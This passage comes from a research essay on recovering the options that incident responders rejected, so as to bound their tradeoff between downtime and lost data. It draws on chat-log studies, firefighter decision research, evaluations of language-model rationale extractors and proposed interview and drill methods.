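SNAFUcatchers calls for ways to find out how engineers weigh alternative actions and decide what to sacrifice. The methods in these studies could do this if researchers coded the actions engineers declined as carefully as the hypotheses they dismissed.

Diagnoses still matter because they affect how long responders expect a repair to take, and the limit on w depends on that estimate. A diagnosis can also explain why an option disappeared from the discussion. If a team stops discussing a server switch because both groups of servers are slow, it dropped the option because switching wouldn't help, so the omission doesn't reflect the team's values.

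### How often people type their reasons

An analyst can recover a rejected action from chat only if somebody typed it. Alkadhi, Laţa and colleagues (2017), in *Rationale in Development Chat Messages*, measured how often software developers do this. Two of the researchers independently read 8,702 messages from three teams. They labelled any message that raised an issue, proposed an alternative, argued for or against one, or announced a decision, and settled disagreements by discussion.

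They found such content, which they call rationale, in 752 messages, or about 9%. A message could contain more than one kind.

| Element | Share of the messages with rationale |
|---|---|
| Alternative | 51% |
| Issue | 24% |
| Argument for an alternative | 23% |
| Argument against an alternative | 18% |
| Decision | 10% |

Proposals are therefore fairly common among these messages, but objections are scarce in the full log. The 18% is about 135 messages, or one in every 64 the teams sent. Alkadhi and colleagues found that people tended to argue for their own proposals more than against other people's, although objections were slightly more common in one team. The log may therefore contain nothing about why a proposal lost.

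The researchers then linked messages from the same discussion. For 79% of the issues, someone had proposed at least one alternative in the chat. The researchers could identify the decision in 48% of those cases, or about 38% of all issues. They also found an argument for the decision in 48% of the cases where they identified one. The other 21% of issues had neither an alternative nor a decision. Some of those discussions probably happened in person, since one developer wrote, "Probably best if we discuss this in the meeting".

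Missing decisions would be less of a problem in an outage, because the postmortem or command history usually shows what the team did. We can also set a limit on w without recorded reasons, as long as we know the commander weighed the option and turned it down. An objection is useful mainly as evidence that somebody took the option seriously, though it sometimes also shows what downsides they expected.

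These percentages may not apply to incidents. The teams, each with eight or nine students and a project leader, were building mobile apps for companies in a university course. They had months to discuss design details such as buttons and could do it face to face. Incident responders in different cities may have to type more of their deliberations, but they have less time to deliberate. The 48% figure is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many rejected options an incident log will contain.

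### Grading the options in an invented log

The following log is invented for the running example, with each message paraphrased. Dana is the incident commander, and Lee is a junior engineer.

| Line | Time | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 | Priya reports that the primary is down and the replica is five minutes behind. |
| 2 | 02:02 | Tom asks whether the network is at fault. |
| 3 | 02:03 | Priya replies that the network is fine. |
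| 4 | 02:04 | Tom proposes failing over. |
| 5 | 02:05 | Dana tells Tom to hold off until Priya has tried a restart. |
| 6 | 02:11 | Priya reports that the restart failed and a repair would take 90 minutes. |
| 7 | 02:12 | Lee asks whether the site could run in read-only mode. |
| 8 | 02:13 | Tom writes that 90 minutes is too long to be down. |
| 9 | 02:15 | Dana tells Tom to fail over. |
| 10 | 02:25 | Tom reports that the site is back, with five minutes of writes missing. |

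An analyst can begin by marking the two decision points. Dana puts off the failover at 02:05 and orders it at 02:15. The exchange about the network is a diagnosis, so it doesn't count as a decision between actions.

The analyst next lists the feasible actions at each decision point, given the state of the system and the responders' permissions at that minute. Woods recommends mapping the plausible actions before collecting the data, mainly because it saves time. It also stops the analyst from listing only the options that people mentioned. For example, the monitoring data, configuration files and access records might show that at 02:15 the team could have failed over, repaired the primary, turned on read-only mode or restored last night's backup.

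Now the analyst searches the log for each option. People don't always state proposals directly. Lee's proposal is a question, and Priya introduces the repair by estimating how long it would take. The analyst then links each proposal to any objections, which is hard because conversations overlap. Tom's complaint about 90 minutes is clearly an objection to the repair. It may also be a reply to Lee, if Tom thinks that a site where nobody can save anything is still down.

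Each option then gets one of four grades. It is "rejected" if the decision-maker weighed it and chose something else; "deferred" if they put it off, usually until some condition was met; "unanswered" if somebody proposed it but got no clear reply; and "absent" if it doesn't appear at all.

| Option | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fail over | lines 4, 5 and 9 | deferred at 02:05, chosen at 02:15 |
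| Repair in place | lines 6, 8 and 9 | rejected |
| Read-only mode | line 7, possibly line 8 | unanswered |
| Restore last night's backup | none | absent |

Assuming Dana read Priya's estimate and believed it, the rejected repair implies that w is below 16. The words "we failed over" in the postmortem would not have limited w on their own.

The unanswered question about read-only mode leaves two possible limits. If Dana considered it and expected it to count as 30 minutes of downtime, w is below 4. If Dana never saw the question, or agreed with Tom that read-only mode was as bad as being down, the limit stays at 16. The analyst should keep 16 as the main result and report 4 as the limit that would apply if there were evidence that Dana had weighed the option at 30 minutes. Treating every unanswered proposal as a rejection could produce a false limit.

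The deferral is easy to overlook, but it may provide a lower limit, which no failover in this example can do. Suppose that at 02:05 Dana expected the restart to take five minutes and gave it a one-in-five chance of working. Failing over immediately was worth −10 − 5w. Trying the restart first had a 20% chance of costing only five minutes of downtime, and an 80% chance of costing 15 minutes and the lost writes:

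0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−15 − 5w) = −13 − 4w

This is better than failing over immediately only if w is above 3. Together with the rejected repair, that puts w between 3 and 16. But the lower limit depends heavily on how likely Dana thought the restart was to work. It rises to 8 if Dana gave it a one-in-ten chance and falls to zero if Dana gave it a one-in-two chance. None of the ten messages contains that estimate, so the analyst would have to ask Dana or look up how often restarts had worked before.

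Two people should grade the log separately and record the line numbers beside each grade. Woods complains that readers of field studies often can't trace a conclusion back to the data, so they have to accept or reject the whole interpretation. With the table above, someone who reads line 8 as a reply to Lee can change one grade and see how the bound changes.

The work is slow but manageable for a single incident. Alkadhi and colleagues spent about 13 hours per person labeling their messages, at a rate of roughly 11 messages a minute. At that pace, labeling a log of 500 messages would take about 45 minutes, not counting linking the messages or establishing which actions were feasible. An archive of thousands of incidents would need software to do at least the first pass.

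### What silence can mean

The missing backup restore makes no difference here, since failing over causes less downtime and loses less data. But if Lee had never typed line 7, read-only mode would be missing too, and the analyst would have to decide what its absence meant.

Dana may not have thought of the option, which is plausible because experienced responders often consider only one at a time. Dana may also have dismissed it without typing anything, or discussed it aloud. Allspaw reports that Etsy's homepage team had just gathered in a conference room for a lunchtime session when the trouble began. Its members used IRC to diagnose the problem, but anyone still in the room could also have spoken to a colleague.

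Private messages can also hide options. Surfing Complexity's *The Allspaw-Collins effect* (2023) discusses a pattern from Maguire's doctoral research, in which responders leave the main channel and work together in direct messages or a separate chat. They may do this because the incident commander can't keep up with the incoming information and has become a bottleneck. The side conversation lets them concentrate, but people outside it don't know what progress they are making.

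An analyst who finds the private messages has to check who took part as well as the content. If Tom and Lee dropped read-only mode without telling Dana, it was never in Dana's choice set. If Dana took part in the discussion, then Dana considered read-only mode and rejected it, even though the main channel doesn't show this.

Silence after a proposal is also ambiguous. The Etsy engineers mostly relied on agreement among peers before changing the live site. In a team like that, a lack of objections may mean consent, but a proposal that gets no response may have failed. In a busy channel, the proposal may also have scrolled off the screen before anyone read it.

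Other records can sometimes show whether Dana knew about the read-only option. A thumbs-up from Dana on Lee's message would show that Dana had probably read it. The access log might show that Dana opened the instructions for read-only mode at 02:13, or the code repository might contain an undeployed change that would have turned the mode on. Such traces are stronger evidence than a mention of the option in a later review, because they date from before the decision.

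Analysts can also ask engineers who weren't involved in the incident. Woods describes showing such people the evidence available at one moment and asking which actions they would consider. If nearly all of them mention read-only mode, Dana is more likely to have thought of it. If none do, probably nobody thought of it that night. The comparison is imperfect because people in a quiet meeting room have more time to think than a commander at two in the morning.

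The more complete the records are, the more an option's absence from them should lower an analyst's estimate that the operator considered it. Suppose the analyst thinks there's a 50% chance that Dana considered read-only mode, and that if she did, there's a 50% chance it would appear in the chat log. Finding nothing in the log lowers the probability that she considered it only to 33%. If the analyst also has a recording of the call and the private messages, and an option she considered would appear in at least one of the three sources 90% of the time, finding nothing in any of them lowers the probability to about 9%.

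## Language models as readers of incident records

An analyst with a large archive of chat logs would probably use a language model for the first pass. The model would have to find the messages that propose an action, link each proposal to the arguments for and against it, and work out whether the decision-maker accepted it, rejected it or left it open.

The last step is important because a model could find every proposal in Dana's log and still record read-only mode as rejected. This would lower the ceiling on w from 16 to 4 without any evidence that Dana had considered that option.

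### Finding proposals and their arguments

Software researchers have worked on this task for years, mostly to help programmers understand why old code looks the way it does. In *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) built DRMiner, a tool for Jira, where developers discuss bugs and planned changes. Annotators labelled all 2,092 sentences in 30 discussions from three open-source projects. Of these, 343 described a solution, 425 gave an argument and the rest did neither. DRMiner uses one language model to pick out the relevant sentences and another to judge which arguments belong to which solution.

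DRMiner had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.61 for GPT-4. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) with recall (the share of real items that the tool finds). The lead is four percentage points, or a relative 6.6%, which the abstract rounds to 7%. Even that lead is doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues list a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.69 for GPT-4, which would normally give an F1 of about 0.82, well above DRMiner's. The test also covered only three discussions and counted an extracted solution as correct if one of its sentences matched.

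DRMiner did better than GPT-4 at finding arguments, with an F1 of 0.55 against 0.24. But it uses the same label for arguments for and against a solution. It also doesn't record whether the developers adopted the solution, so an analyst would still have to work that out for every proposal.

*Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) presents a method for extracting decisions and the reasons for them from commit messages, the notes that developers attach to code changes. The method doesn't look for rejected options, and it works only on sentences that contain both a decision and its reason. In chat, the decision and the reason are often in separate messages. For example, Tom complains about the repair two minutes before Dana's order.

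Questions are also hard to interpret, since only some, like Lee's, are proposals. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a tool that found every explicit requirement in its test, though 27% of those it reported were wrong. Some errors occurred when people added "right?" to confirm that a task was already automatic, and the model took the remark as a request to automate it. During an outage, "we're still on the old primary, right?" could similarly be mistaken for a proposal to stay there.

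### Working out what happened to a proposal

da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, tackle a problem closer to incident chat. Their tool turns transcripts of software design meetings into records of what the team decided and which alternatives it rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracts the decisions, checks them for overlaps and omissions, and revises the list. The tool then adds background from the web and from other projects' decision records.

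Da Silva and Gama tested GADR on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Experienced architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions, of which GADR covered about 18. They give no separate score for rejected alternatives.

Some of GADR's errors would matter greatly to an analyst estimating w. It recorded one team's tentative ideas about a game's structure as decisions. In another team's record, it listed Lambda, an Amazon service for running code, as a rejected alternative, although da Silva and Gama count that discussion as tentative too. If it made the same mistake with Lee's unanswered question, it would record a rejection by Dana.

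In two of the meetings, the architects also missed decisions that GADR found and the transcripts supported. An option that appears only in a model's list may therefore be real.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measure how well their tool, Argus, identifies rejected options. Argus reads the written discussion around a code change and labels sentences that describe alternatives, meaning solutions that developers discussed but didn't use. Two people first labelled the discussions of 63 changes by hand. They found alternatives for only nine changes, and none of these were in the commit messages. A programmer who read only the commit message wouldn't learn what the alternatives were, just as someone who reads only "we failed over" doesn't learn what else the operators could have done.

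The main test covered 50 changes and 2,280 sentences. Ten of those sentences described an alternative. Sun and colleagues tried three models and also rewrote the prompt to suit the two newer ones.

| Model and prompt | Found | Missed | Wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, original prompt | 8 | 2 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2, original prompt | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2, its own prompt | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, original prompt | 6 | 4 | 58 |
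| Gemini 3 Flash, its own prompt | 6 | 4 | 38 |

About five in six of the alternatives reported by o4-mini, the model Argus uses, were wrong. Rewriting the prompts removed many false reports but produced no additional real alternatives. Ten sentences are too few to rank the models. Developers have since released stronger models, so error rates may be lower now.

The results look poor partly because alternatives were rare. Argus mislabelled only about 2% of the other sentences as alternatives, but there were 227 of those sentences for every real alternative. Proposals may be more common in incident chat. In the student chat that Alkadhi and colleagues labelled, about 4% of messages proposed an alternative. If Argus had the same error rates on a log like that, about two-thirds of the proposals it reported would be real, although the team would have adopted some of them.

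Several of Argus's mistakes closely resemble ones a model could make when reading outage records. In one discussion, one person suggested a workaround and another replied that the app already used it, but Argus still reported it as an alternative. In another, Argus reported the solution the developers adopted as one they had passed over. It also missed a developer's decision to go back to an earlier version of the software, perhaps because this looked like a step in debugging. Responders would call that a rollback, and an analyst needs to catch those.

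Argus also writes summaries, which can make a mislabelled sentence harder to spot. It summarised alternatives for 14 of the 50 changes, but the human annotators had found no alternatives for nine of those 14.

### Plausible options that nobody raised

A language model has learned a lot about databases, so it can suggest read-only mode without any input from Lee. This is useful during an outage but a problem when the model is supposed to report what somebody else considered.

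In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five older models for the reasons behind 100 design decisions. The models produced between 63% and 72% of the arguments that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts'. The researchers judged most of the extra arguments helpful, but these would mislead anyone trying to find out why the experts made their choice.

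Background material can cause the same problem. GADR's record for the student game included a requirement to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these figures in the meeting, and da Silva and Gama traced them to another project's record. A borrowed figure can distort the inferred value of w as badly as an invented option. Suppose a model reading Dana's log copies a 40-minute repair estimate from an earlier outage. Dana's rejection of the repair would then seem to put w below 6, but the real estimate of 90 minutes supports only an upper bound of 16.

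*Think Before You Code* (Mehra, 2026) has a format that would suit an analyst well, with fields for the options developers compared, the criteria they used and the option they preferred. But language models produced the reference labels, so a model could score well by making the same mistakes as those models. The benchmark also hides the developers' comments from the models it tests, so it measures whether a model can come up with similar considerations by itself rather than whether it can read a discussion accurately.

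Research on incident records has focused on other information, such as the causes and fixes in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues. Chu and colleagues found that models could extract basic facts from cloud companies' reports with 75–95% accuracy, depending on the company. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at extracting locations from Amazon's reports from 48% to 97%. The same change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at categorising the affected service from 90% to 68%. Deciding whether a proposal was rejected or left open is also a categorisation task, so a few examples may not be enough to teach it.

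*SLS-Bench* (2026) uses synthetic data to test summaries of incident logs. The best models scored close to the maximum for diagnosis, but their scores for supporting the account with detailed log evidence mostly levelled off at 0.7–0.8.

None of these studies tests whether a model can recover rejected options from incident chat. Argus comes closest, but Sun and colleagues left chat out because they found no public channels for the projects they studied.

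### When an invented option does harm

If a model lists an option as rejected when the decision-maker never considered it, the harm depends on the option and on the true value of w.

In the cases below, the team failed over and an analyst used the model's list to set a ceiling on w. An automated agent then faces the same outage with failover (F), repair (R) and read-only mode (O) all available. It follows Lazzati and Metelli's rule and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. The last column gives the agent's actual loss, in equivalent minutes of downtime.

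| Model's error | Team's real options | True w | Ceiling on w | Agent's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invents read-only mode | F, R | 10 | 4 (false) | F | 30 |
| invents read-only mode | F, R | 2 | 4 (true) | F | 0 |
| misses read-only mode | F, R, O | 2 | 16 (true) | O | 10 |
| invents a backup restore | F, R | 10 | 16 (true) | O | 0 |

If a language model wrongly lists read-only mode among the options the team rejected, the error does harm only if w is above 4. If the team did reject read-only mode and the model misses this, the only effect is that the agent is more careful with data than the team would be.

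Inventing the backup restore has no effect on the ceiling here, though it could mislead an analyst who counts options instead of comparing them.

Missing options can do more damage across an archive than in a single record. If a model regularly missed rejected failovers, the analyst would have no lower limits on w, even if many teams had accepted long outages to protect their data. And if a model misses rollbacks more often than other options, a statistical estimate could be biased no matter how many logs the model processes.

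Sun and colleagues treated missing a sentence as worse than including a false one, because a later step or a human reader can discard the extras. That makes sense for a tool that helps programmers look things up. An analyst setting bounds on w should usually treat wrongly including an option as worse than missing one, at least for options that would tighten a bound. Weak evidence is acceptable for including the backup restore, but including read-only mode requires a message showing that Dana weighed it.

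### A test for incident chat

None of the studies above has tested a model on the whole task with real incident chat. The design below is a proposal, although it borrows some parts from existing work.

The test should use incidents that were absent from the model's training data. A model trained on GitHub's 2018 analysis could name the options GitHub rejected without interpreting any of the chat messages. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using only discussions that began after their models' training data ended. This precaution can leave a small sample. Including GPT-4o would have left them with 28 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Unpublished company logs would avoid the shortage, provided that nobody had used them for training. Some of the incidents should contain no rejected options, so that the test can detect a model that always reports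 some.

For each decision, the model should receive only the records up to that point, including the message that announces the choice, because the postmortem and any later discussion could introduce options identified only in hindsight. Timestamps matter within the incident too. Priya didn't estimate until 02:11 that the repair would take 90 minutes. A model that ignored the times might infer that at 02:05 Dana chose a 90-minute repair over failing over, which would put w above 16. Ten minutes later, Dana chose to fail over instead of waiting for that repair, which puts w below 16, so the misreading alone would create a contradiction.

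The model should quote a message for every option it lists, and another for the option's status. If no evidence shows that the decision-maker saw the proposal, the model should mark it as open. A simple program can check that each quotation appears in the log at the stated time, which would catch figures borrowed from another project. It wouldn't catch every error, because the workaround that Argus misreported came from a real sentence. A person would still have to check whether the quotation supports the label.

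Before seeing the model's list, responders should label the options they weighed, since a plausible suggestion could influence what they remember. Two other people should separately label the options that appear in the log. If Dana silently considered read-only mode and Lee never mentioned it, a model that leaves it out has correctly read an incomplete log. With both sets of labels, researchers can tell whether the model missed an option in the log or the log never included it.

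The results should give separate rates for missed and invented options, along with the number of invented options that would make a bound false. Suppose Dana rejected only the repair, and a model lists the repair, read-only mode and the backup restore as rejected. It has missed no options and invented two, one of which produces an unsupported ceiling of 4, and its F1 score is 0.5. A model that lists no rejected options never produces a false bound but scores zero, so ranking by F1 would put the model more likely to mislead the analyst first.

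The test also has to be much larger than existing ones. Argus found eight of ten alternatives, which is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%. Measuring a rate of 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 rejected options. At two per incident, that would require 125 incidents, and probably more because errors within one incident are likely to be related.

Researchers could also check the model without asking responders anything, by deleting Lee's question from the log and running the model again on the rest. If the model still lists read-only mode as an option that Dana rejected, it is using information about databases from its training, because that option appears nowhere else in the log.

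## Asking responders what they considered

If Dana thought of read-only mode but typed nothing about it, the log won't show it, and somebody would have to ask her. But people who make fast decisions for a living often report that they considered only one option.

The best-known evidence comes from firefighting. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went through the decisions one at a time, asking what the officer knew, which other options they considered and why they chose as they did.

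This produced 156 decision points. In 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what normally works in it, which the researchers called a recognition-primed decision. In 11, the officer had to invent a response. Officers compared options side by side in only 18 (just under 12%). The researchers had expected officers to compare two options at a time, and their interviewers considered other explanations only when they found no sign of deliberation. The questions therefore probably didn't push officers towards the single-option answer.

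The evidence for the officers' alternatives is weaker. Klein and colleagues counted a moment as a decision point if the officer could have done something else, and they admit that this part of the analysis was "largely inferential", because officers rarely saw themselves as choosing among alternatives. When an officer couldn't name another option, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried. Sometimes they suggested options themselves. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, defends this broad definition of a decision as a commitment to one course of action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never identifies them. Alternatives the officer never identified belong in the feasible set but not in the choice set.

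The percentages are also less exact than they look. The researchers didn't formally test whether two people would code the same interview alike, and they report 16 comparisons in their discussion but 18 in their table. Eleven of the incidents were more than three years old. Still, follow-up work also found that side-by-side comparison was uncommon. Calderwood, Crandall and Klein (1987) studied experienced and inexperienced commanders and put it at 18% in their abstract, while Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, give the figure for that study as under 12.5%. The novices compared options more than the experts did.

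These findings suggest that a log may have no missing options to recover. Suppose Dana sees a dead primary and a healthy replica and fails over because that's the standard response, without considering anything else. Her choice set was {F}, so the log isn't missing a rejected option. Her choice puts no limit on w, and better records wouldn't change that. If people decide in outages the way they do in fires, most decisions in an archive are of this kind.

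The 12% figure understates how many decisions are useful, because revealed preference doesn't require a side-by-side comparison. One officer had to rescue a woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of a standard harness, imagined fitting it and saw that moving her would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, failed to find a simple way of adapting it, and settled on a ladder belt, all in under a minute. He never compared two options directly, but he rejected two and accepted a third, so he must have thought the third was better. Klein and colleagues found more than one option in 28 of the 156 decisions, or 18%.

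The same officer realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to the woman's wrists, a clear case of a hindsight option.

### What a habit can reveal

Someone who acts out of habit may still have preferences that shaped the habit earlier. At a house fire, another officer sent his crew in through the building with a hose. He hadn't considered spraying water through the back windows, which might have been quicker, because it would have driven the fire further into the house. When the interviewers pressed him, he explained that an attack from the back could be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the neighbours. He also thought other officers attacked from the back too often because they wanted to protect their crews. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, tells what may be the same story, about a firefighter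 who insisted he never made decisions.

That officer's rule reveals a good deal about how he weighs lives, property and danger to his crew. The interviewers learned the rule by asking when he would act differently, which works better for this purpose than asking what else he considered.

An analyst could do the same with Dana. Suppose she habitually fails over when the replica is less than ten minutes behind, and otherwise repairs the primary. If failing over takes 10 minutes and a repair takes 90, her cutoff implies a w of about 8, since ten minutes of lost writes then offset the 80 minutes saved. But perhaps she learned the habit at a previous company, where repairs took 30 minutes. The same cutoff would then imply a w of about 2. Or she may have copied it from a colleague without asking what it was for, in which case it reflects the colleague's priorities.

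The evidence for this reply is a few explanations that officers gave when questioned. They show that an expert can state the conditions behind a habit, but not that those conditions produced it. The officer might have worked some of them out during the interview.

### What accepting one option can reveal

Even a person who considers only one option usually checks it. Klein's 2008 article describes commanders imagining how an action would unfold, then taking it, adapting it or moving on to another. They were looking for the first option that would work, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An option that passes the check must have been good enough for the person, so accepting it gives some evidence of their threshold.

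This may tell the analyst little about w. Suppose Dana accepts any plan equivalent to at most T minutes of downtime. She fails over in the running example, so 10 + 5w is at most T. Since the analyst doesn't know T, w could still be anything. On another night the replica is 20 minutes behind and she refuses to fail over, so 10 + 20w is more than T. Together, the two decisions prove only that w is above zero.

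To get further, the analyst needs decisions that involve downtime alone. If Dana once accepted a 60-minute repair and once refused a 120-minute one, T is at least 60 and below 120. Her two failover decisions then put w above 2.5 and below 22. This bound holds even if she never compared two options, but it assumes that her threshold stayed the same across all four incidents. Thresholds probably change, since someone who has been up all night may accept a plan they would have refused at noon.

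The rescue is good evidence that people test options against some standard of acceptability, but not that the standard is a stable number. An analyst also can't count on finding options that failed the test and led to a search for others, because experts' first ideas tend to be good enough that they seldom reject one. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes a test in which 16 skilled chess players thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves playable, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas were among them.

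### When teams compare more options

Several people usually work on a software outage, which can last for hours, and they discuss it in writing. These differences from a house fire may matter here.

Taynor and colleagues provide the best evidence that teams with more time deliberate more. They followed the managers who coordinated thousands of people during a month-long group of forest fires, and examined 110 decision points.

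| Who decided | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|
| City fire commanders (Klein and colleagues) | 12% |
| Experienced and novice commanders (Calderwood, Crandall and Klein) | 18%, or under 12.5% |
| Forest fire managers (Taynor and colleagues) | 45% |

The managers mostly relied on recognition in their own specialities. They compared options in most of the decisions that affected other teams, such as how to divide the fires between commands. The 45% is somewhat high because the researchers counted a decision as a comparison if the manager compared options at any stage. Still, the gap is wide, and two coders agreed on how the managers had chosen their actions in 94% of a small sample.

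Unfamiliar emergencies seem to have a similar effect. Three of the incidents in the city study came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week and was beyond anything the local chiefs had seen. They argued over nearly every action and took a day off to plan. Klein and colleagues describe about 59% of the decisions there as deliberate, though they class only 8 of the 22 that way in their table. CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making* explains that commanders can match patterns only if they have handled many similar incidents. Shortland, Alison and colleagues, in *Choice and Consequence*, study what they call least-worst decisions, which arise in rare, high-stakes incidents where demand exceeds resources.

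Klein's 1997 review adds some conditions that favour comparing options, including ample time, team members with conflicting priorities, and a need to justify the choice to others. Long outages often meet all of these conditions. GitLab's engineers, for example, had time to weigh several fixes for their expired certificates. None of the conditions apply when an engineer restarts a server alone at three in the morning.

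However, none of this research covers software teams, and a team can write a lot without comparing options. In all three of the Etsy discussions about what to do, the engineers did what somebody had proposed. This is at least as consistent with testing one idea at a time as with choosing among several. An analyst should therefore expect to find rejected options mainly in long, unfamiliar outages that involve several teams. Those are also the outages that companies are most likely to write up at length.

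### Helping people remember

Interviews can reveal motives that no log would contain. One officer at a gas leak considered whether to break into an empty house or look for a key. He decided against breaking in because he worried that the public saw firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". The utility formula in the running example has no term for that worry, and an analyst who knew only the officer's actions might have concluded that he thought the leak was minor.

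But psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what influenced them, based on experiments in which participants were unaware of the effects of certain stimuli. Klein and colleagues cite several replies, including one by Ericsson and Simon, and point out that many of the people in those experiments were speculating about their motives in general instead of recalling an event. Their own interviewers asked what an officer was seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, and never simply why the officer had done something. Officers also firmly denied having considered options that the interviewers suggested, so they weren't just being agreeable. Even so, the researchers present their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

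Experts might deny that they hesitated, for example out of pride in knowing what to do. An engineer asked in a review whether the team considered read-only mode has the opposite incentive and is tempted to answer yes, because a careful person would have considered it.

Delay may also make decisions seem more deliberate. Taynor and colleagues conducted some interviews during the fires, mostly within two days of the decision, and others three and five months later. Instant recognition and an automatic response accounted for 38% of the decisions in the early interviews and 23% in the later ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the later interviews may have favoured weightier decisions. But if delay caused the difference, an analyst who waits five months will hear about some comparisons that never took place.

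Giving people records from the event to prompt their memories, known as cued recall, should help with some of this. The fire interviewers did a version of it with their timelines, partly because earlier research on eyewitnesses found that recounting an event from different perspectives improves accuracy. Outages leave much better cues than fires do, since Dana can look at the same graphs she saw at 02:15.

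The order of the questions matters, because a cue can also plant a memory. If the interviewer starts by showing Dana the message in which Lee asked about read-only mode, Dana may feel sure that she read it at the time. A safer interview would start with her own account, then show her only the alerts and graphs up to 02:15. The interviewer would ask what she expected to happen and what else she had in mind, and only then show her Lee's message. If she brings up read-only mode before seeing the message, that's fairly strong evidence that she considered it. If she remembers it only afterwards, the analyst should leave it graded as unanswered.

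Dana can also supply numbers that the log lacks, such as how likely she thought the restart was to work. She now knows that it failed, so she may give too low a figure. A range would show her uncertainty better than a single number.

An interviewer could test how reliable the answers are by asking about an option that nobody could have considered, such as a tool the company installed a month after the outage. If several people remember considering it, the interviewer has reason to trust their other memories less. No study cited here has tested this check or measured how often cued recall recovers options that people actually rejected.

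Interviews also take a lot of time. The fire interviews generally took two hours, usually with two interviewers, and coding each incident took another three to seven. At that rate, 50 outages would take at least 250 hours, so a company would have to limit interviews to the outages where learning of a rejected option would most change the estimate of w.

### Vignettes and drills

Researchers can avoid the memory problem with a vignette study, in which participants read about a case the researchers invented and explain what they would do. In *Impossible Decision*, for example, Reader, Reddy and Brett (2018) used vignettes to interview 24 intensive-care clinicians about tradeoffs such as discharging a patient early to free a bed for someone sicker.

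Maguire and Nash presented a vignette to 27 people from the software industry, who answered alone or in pairs. About 64% were individual contributors (staff who don't manage others), 20% were managers and 16% were senior leaders. In the vignette, a bug in a last-minute change left some services using personal data in breach of a new law. The situation got worse in stages and eventually became public. At each stage, the researchers asked participants what they were considering, whom they would involve and how they would limit the harm.

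All three groups thought about how the system had failed and how the failure affected the system and customers. Their other concerns differed by role, as did the people they would bring in. Some participants wanted to keep lawyers or executives out of the main channel and talk to them privately, which is another reason a chat log may not contain the most important discussion.

Participants suggested a wider range of stopgaps as the incident went on, such as feeding fake data to services that couldn't be fixed quickly, or paying fines for a while and reporting the violations to regulators. A company would be unlikely to publish that last option, whether or not it took it. Participants' priorities also shifted from financial loss towards the company's reputation. News that the incident had become public had less effect than might be expected, because most participants had taken it seriously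 since learning that it broke the law.

The study's participants volunteered and described their own seniority, and job titles mean different things at different companies. Only about four were senior leaders, and Maguire and Nash suspect that the length of the exercise put others off. Differences between the groups are therefore best read as leads for further research. The open questions suited the aim of learning what people think about, but they can't produce a value for w.

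A vignette with fixed options could put both a lower and an upper limit on w with three questions. Suppose engineers have to choose between failing over, with 10 minutes of downtime, and a 90-minute repair, and the replica's lag differs in each question. Failing over is better only if w is below 80 divided by the lag in minutes, so lags of 5, 10 and 20 minutes test whether w is below 16, 8 and 4 respectively. An engineer who would fail over at a lag of 5 minutes but not at 10 has a w between 8 and 16.

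A vignette that lists the options guarantees that people consider them, so it measures preferences but not which options people would think of by themselves. A drill can measure which options they think of. The company breaks a test copy of the database, makes sure that read-only mode works, and watches what the on-call team does without telling them that the mode is available. The analyst knows which options were feasible and can ask the team minutes later which ones they considered.

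Using both methods would help separate attention from preference. Suppose 70% of engineers choose read-only mode when a vignette lists it, but only 20% use it in a drill. If the drill doesn't change what they want, and thinking of the option is unrelated to liking it, about 29% of them thought of it in the drill. A drill can measure this only once, because everyone who took part then knows about read-only mode, which changes their choice sets in the next real outage.

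### Notes written during the incident

The most direct way to find out what responders considered is to have them write it down before they know the outcome. At 02:15, Dana might write, "Failing over. Rejected 90-minute repair. Expect 10 minutes down, 5 minutes of writes lost." This note would take her perhaps half a minute and would give the analyst a decision-maker, a rejected option and a forecast.

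Half a minute is a long time at the worst moment of an outage, so someone other than the commander could write the note and ask her to confirm it. Maguire and Nash want to study an alternative, discussing tradeoffs in the review after an incident. That takes no time during the outage but brings back the problems of memory and hindsight.

The form must also accept "none" as an answer. If Dana failed over without thinking of anything else, a compulsory box for rejected options will push her to make one up, and the analyst will get a false bound on w. If she truthfully answers "none", the analyst knows to leave the decision out of the calculation.

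Having to write a note can change the decision it records. People are more likely to compare options when they must justify a choice, so a commander who knows a note is due may look for a second option she would otherwise have skipped. The company might welcome that if there's time, but the choices of teams that write notes may then be a poor guide to how other teams decide.

### Whether people do what they say

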